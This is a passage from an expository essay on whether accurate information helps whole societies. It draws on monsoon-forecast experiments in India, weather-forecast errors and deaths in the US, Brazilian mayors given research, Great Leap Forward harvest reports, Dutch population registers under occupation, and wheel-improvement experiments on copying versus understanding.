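A society of well-informed people can still do badly, for example when a public forecast destroys the market for insurance or every driver learns of the same shortcut. So we also need evidence about whole communities and their governments. In field experiments, accurate information has changed what farmers and mayors do, and the farmers became slightly better off. But each experiment took place in one country, so none tests whether understanding helps societies with very different values.

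### What a fair test would need

An ideal test would be like the one for training in reasoning, but with whole societies that have different goals, such as wealth or piety. Researchers would give better information to a randomly chosen half of the societies and measure how well each one did by its own values.

Nobody can run an experiment that assigns knowledge to whole countries, and comparing countries as they are is a poor substitute. Rich countries can afford better schools and statistics, so they may be well informed because they are rich. Country rankings also tend to use measures such as income and life expectancy, which are a poor guide to how well a society is doing by its own values if it would willingly give up some of both for more time at prayer.

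It can also be unclear whose values count as the society's own. If the secret police find out who the government's critics are, the government gets more of what it wants and the critics get less.

Experiments with villages and towns avoid the problem of wealth by assigning information at random, but researchers still have to choose what counts as doing well.

### Telling farmers when the rain will come

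Farmers in the Indian state of Telangana have to decide how much land to plant and which crops to grow before they know when the monsoon will start. Late rain shortens the growing season and reduces cotton yields about two and a half times as much as rice yields. In *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments*, Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025) offered farmers in 100 randomly chosen villages a forecast of the start of the monsoon, and compared them with farmers in 100 villages who weren't offered one. Farmers in another 50 villages could get insurance against late rain. In 37 of the previous 50 years, the forecast had been within a week of the actual date.

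The researchers asked each farmer to spread ten beans over a row of two-week periods to show when they expected the rain. They divided the farmers into three equal groups according to whether they expected it early, at about the average time, or late. That year's forecast was for an average monsoon, which was bad news for the early group and good news for the late group. If the farmers understood and believed the forecast, the early group should plant less and the late group should plant more.

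The table compares farmers in the forecast villages with farmers in the control villages who had started with similar expectations.

| | Expected early rain | Expected average rain | Expected late rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land planted (control average 2.12 hectares) | −0.48 | −0.07 | +0.44 |
| Spending on seeds, labour and other inputs (control average $1,443) | −$130 | −$57 | +$442 |
| Farm profit (control average $971) | −$401 | −$119 | −$65 |

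For land and spending, the differences between the first and last columns are too large to attribute to chance. The average amount of land across all three groups hardly changed, so looking only at the average would wrongly suggest that farmers ignored the forecast.

Farm profits are harder to interpret. Farmers who heard bad news earned less from farming, but some may have made up for it by putting more work into other businesses. Farmers who heard good news spent more without earning more, perhaps because floods in July destroyed the extra crops. Among the 46% of farmers who reported no flood losses, good news raised production by 57%. But the researchers hadn't planned this comparison, and profits varied too much to show whether those farmers earned more.

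Burlig and colleagues also found higher living standards in the forecast villages. Food consumption per person was 7% higher, and an index that also covered other spending, savings and possessions was 0.06 standard deviations higher. The index gain is small and only just statistically significant. Both results come from a year when the rain arrived as predicted. In a year when the forecast was wrong, farmers who trusted it might have done worse than their neighbours, so the value of relying on it depends on the average over both kinds of year.

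In *Forecasting Profitability*, Rosenzweig and Udry studied how farmers respond to the Indian government's monsoon forecasts, which are more accurate in some areas than in others. Farmers responded more strongly where the forecasts were more accurate, and not at all where they had no predictive value.

### Do better forecasts save lives?

Nearly every society wants to keep its people alive, so deaths are a better measure than profits of whether accurate information helps societies with different values. *Fatal Errors* (Shrader, Bakkensen and Lemoine, 2023) compared deaths across the United States with errors in weather forecasts over 12 years. More people died when the forecast was milder than the actual weather, but no fewer died when it was more extreme.

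This asymmetry makes accuracy valuable. Suppose forecasts of a heatwave are too low half the time and too high half the time, and each low forecast leads to ten extra deaths while each high one prevents none. The errors then lead to an average of five extra deaths per forecast, and reducing them saves lives. If each high forecast instead prevented ten deaths, the effects would cancel out and better forecasts would not reduce total deaths.

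Shrader and colleagues estimate that making forecasts 50% more accurate would save 2,200 lives a year. Their result also suggests that forecasters couldn't save lives by exaggerating. However, an occasional accidental error differs from a policy of exaggeration, which people would probably learn to discount.

Shrader and colleagues calculate that Americans would be willing to pay $112 billion for this improvement over the rest of the century, and point out that this far exceeds the National Weather Service's annual budget of about $1 billion. But the $112 billion covers more than 75 years, which is about $1.5 billion a year if spread evenly. Whether the improvement is worth buying depends on how much it would add to the budget.

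### Giving research to mayors

A government also has to be willing to use what it learns. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with local governments in Brazil, where mayors have a lot of control over local policy.

In the first, 764 officials, mostly mayors, estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores. They could then exchange tickets in a lottery, whose prize was a trip to the United States, for the results of a real study. They gave up tickets worth about $36 on average, and more for larger studies. Officials who saw the results moved their estimates towards the study's findings on average, though about a quarter didn't change theirs.

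The second experiment tested whether information changes policy. The researchers randomly invited 881 of 1,818 mayors at a convention to a 45-minute talk on evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. About 38% of those invited came. One to two years later, 32% of the towns whose mayors had not been invited were sending such letters. Attending the talk raised the chance that a mayor's town sent them by 10 percentage points. Averaged over all the invited mayors, including those who didn't attend, the increase was about 4 points.

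Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence may not have persuaded the mayors. Some may only have learned that the letters exist, or been reminded that unpaid taxes were a problem, and a recommendation without the evidence might have worked as well. But the talk had no effect on whether mayors used another common policy, financial rewards for paying taxes, so it didn't just make them keener to collect tax in general.

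The researchers measured whether towns sent letters, but not how much tax the towns collected or whether residents were better off. If the letters work as well in Brazil as in the earlier studies, the mayors got more of the tax revenue they wanted, though residents who had been avoiding tax might have preferred a less informed mayor.

### False harvest reports in China

In 1958 Mao Zedong's government began the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to turn China into an industrial power within a few years. The government merged village cooperatives into huge communes and moved millions of farmers into making steel and building dams. Local officials won praise for reporting record harvests and risked punishment for reporting ordinary ones. The government announced a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes for 1958 but later accepted that the true figure was about 200 million.

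The 1959 harvest was smaller still, at about 170 million tonnes. Yet the state took roughly 40% of it, a larger share than before, and exported about 4 million tonnes. Estimates of deaths in the 1959–61 famine range from about 15 million to 45 million. The government's own plans also failed because of the famine, and by 1961 it was importing grain and sending millions of workers from the cities back to the farms.

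Scholars disagree about how much of this to blame on false information. Amartya Sen argued that the government's own propaganda misled it into thinking it had 100 million more tonnes of grain than it did, and that a free press would have exposed the mistake. Wei Li and Dennis Tao Yang attributed most of the fall in output to moving labour and other resources out of farming and to taking so much grain that farmers were too hungry to work well. Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared found that the 1959 harvest was large enough to prevent mass starvation if everyone had shared it. They blamed a system that set each region's quota in advance and couldn't adjust when the harvest fell short, which means it can fail even when everyone reports honestly.

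Mao had also heard the truth from at least one senior colleague, his defence minister Peng Dehuai, who wrote to him in July 1959 criticising the exaggerated reports and the campaign's failures. Mao dismissed Peng and began purging other critics. False reports therefore better explain why the state first demanded too much grain than why it kept doing so.

### Population registers in the occupied Netherlands

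Accurate information can also serve a murderous goal. When Germany invaded the Netherlands in May 1940, Dutch municipalities kept a card recording each resident's address and religion. A Dutch civil servant, Jacob Lentz, then designed an identity card that was very hard to forge. In January 1941 the occupiers ordered Jews to register, and nearly all of them did. Officials could check the new lists against the old cards, which made it difficult for Jews to hide.

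About a quarter of the Jews in the Netherlands survived, compared with about 60% in Belgium and 75% in France. The registers can't explain the whole difference, since Belgian municipalities also kept population registers and the occupiers made Jews register there too. The historians Pim Griffioen and Ron Zeller, who compared the three countries, emphasise that the German police had more freedom to organise deportations from the Netherlands, and that large networks for hiding people formed there only after most of the deportations. In France, many Jews could flee to the south, which Germany didn't occupy until November 1942. Marnix Croes found that survival varied widely between Dutch towns, although they all kept the same kind of register.

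If the registers helped the occupiers find people, they are an example of understanding that helps whatever the goal, even one that most Dutch people hated. In March 1943 a resistance group tried to make the occupiers less well informed by setting fire to Amsterdam's registry, and destroyed part of its records. Accurate information could also save people when it reached them in time. In Denmark that autumn, a German diplomat leaked the date of the planned arrests of Jews, and more than 7,000 Jews escaped to Sweden.

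### Improving a wheel without understanding it

Many researchers who study how cultures change think societies can do well without much understanding. People make small changes to a tool and copy the versions that work best, and after many generations they have a bow or a kayak that no single person could have designed.

In 2019 Maxime Derex and colleagues tested this idea in Lille with a wheel that rolled down a one-metre track and had a movable weight on each of its four spokes. Fourteen chains of five students tried to make it go faster. Each student had five attempts and could see the previous student's last two settings and speeds. The average speed at the end of a student's turn rose from 124 metres an hour for the first in the chain to 146 for the fifth. The maximum possible was about 154.

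After their attempts, the students looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster. The first students in the chains got 4.6 right on average and the last got 4.5, compared with 3.3 expected from guessing. So the students' understanding didn't improve along the chains, even though the wheels did.

In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory of how the wheel worked, but the wheels didn't improve noticeably faster. The wheel's speed depends on how close the weights are to the hub and whether they are balanced around it. Most students who inherited a useful theory got one that covered only one of these factors. They mainly tried wheels that fitted the theory, and did better on questions about that factor but worse on questions about the other. A partly correct theory can therefore discourage people from looking for what it leaves out.

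Psychologists in Lyon doubted the test. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* explains that every question offered "no difference" as an answer, which was always wrong. A student who expected each of the three answers to be right equally often might choose it about three times in ten and lose a mark each time. The Lyon team built their own wheel and wrote longer tests without that option. In their experiment, understanding increased along with speed.

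This weakens the claim that understanding stayed the same, but it doesn't show that understanding made the wheels faster. Later students in a chain saw better wheels and may have learned why those wheels were better by looking at them.

*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024) reports a third version, run in Gothenburg with 90 participants. Some had to explain their reasoning as they went, and others passed on their two best settings instead of their last two. In all three cities, the wheels came close to the maximum speed by the fourth person in the chain. Högberg and colleagues argue that the experiment can't settle whether reasoning or copying drives the improvement, because it records what people do but not how they think.

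The students in Lille tended to choose arrangements that gave the wheel a good start, even if they couldn't explain why. They weren't choosing at random from the 20,736 possible wheels (four weights with 12 possible positions each), of which a chain tried only 25. The experiment is evidence that people can improve a tool without a correct theory of it, but not that they can do so with no understanding at all.

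### When copying can replace understanding

According to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of experiments on cultural evolution, a technology can improve without accurate causal understanding as long as people selectively copy successful solutions. The wheel suits this process because an attempt takes about half a minute, a bad one does no harm, and the computer reports the exact speed. A small change to a good wheel also usually produces another fairly good wheel. If speeds were randomly distributed across the settings, the no-free-lunch theorem would apply, and knowing a predecessor's best setting wouldn't help anyone find a better one.

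Success is harder to copy when luck has a large effect on results. Suppose a new seed raises yields by 5% on average, but luck typically moves the yield of any one plot by 20%. If a farmer compares one plot of each seed, the better seed will have the higher yield only about 57% of the time. With 100 plots of each, it will have the higher average yield about 96% of the time. Farmers in a region with many farms can therefore discover that the seed is better, without knowing why, by pooling their results. A government that imposes one policy everywhere at once can't make this kind of comparison.

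Copying also works badly when conditions change from year to year. The farmers in Telangana got most of their information about the coming season from other farmers. Their average expectation was close to the date the rain came, but that was an average year. Long experience can teach a village when the monsoon usually starts, but not whether it will be late in a particular year. The farmers needed a forecast to know that, from people who had studied what happens in the months before the monsoon.

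A change of goal causes a similar problem. If the sixth person in a chain wanted the slowest wheel that would still reach the end of the track, they would mostly learn what to avoid from the records of fast wheels. Someone who knew that weights far from the hub make a wheel harder to spin would know at once to move the weights outward.

Finally, people copy what appears to succeed. During the Great Leap Forward, the officials who reported the largest harvests seemed most successful, so others copied their exaggerations. To select for real harvests, the government would have needed someone to weigh the grain and report the weight honestly.
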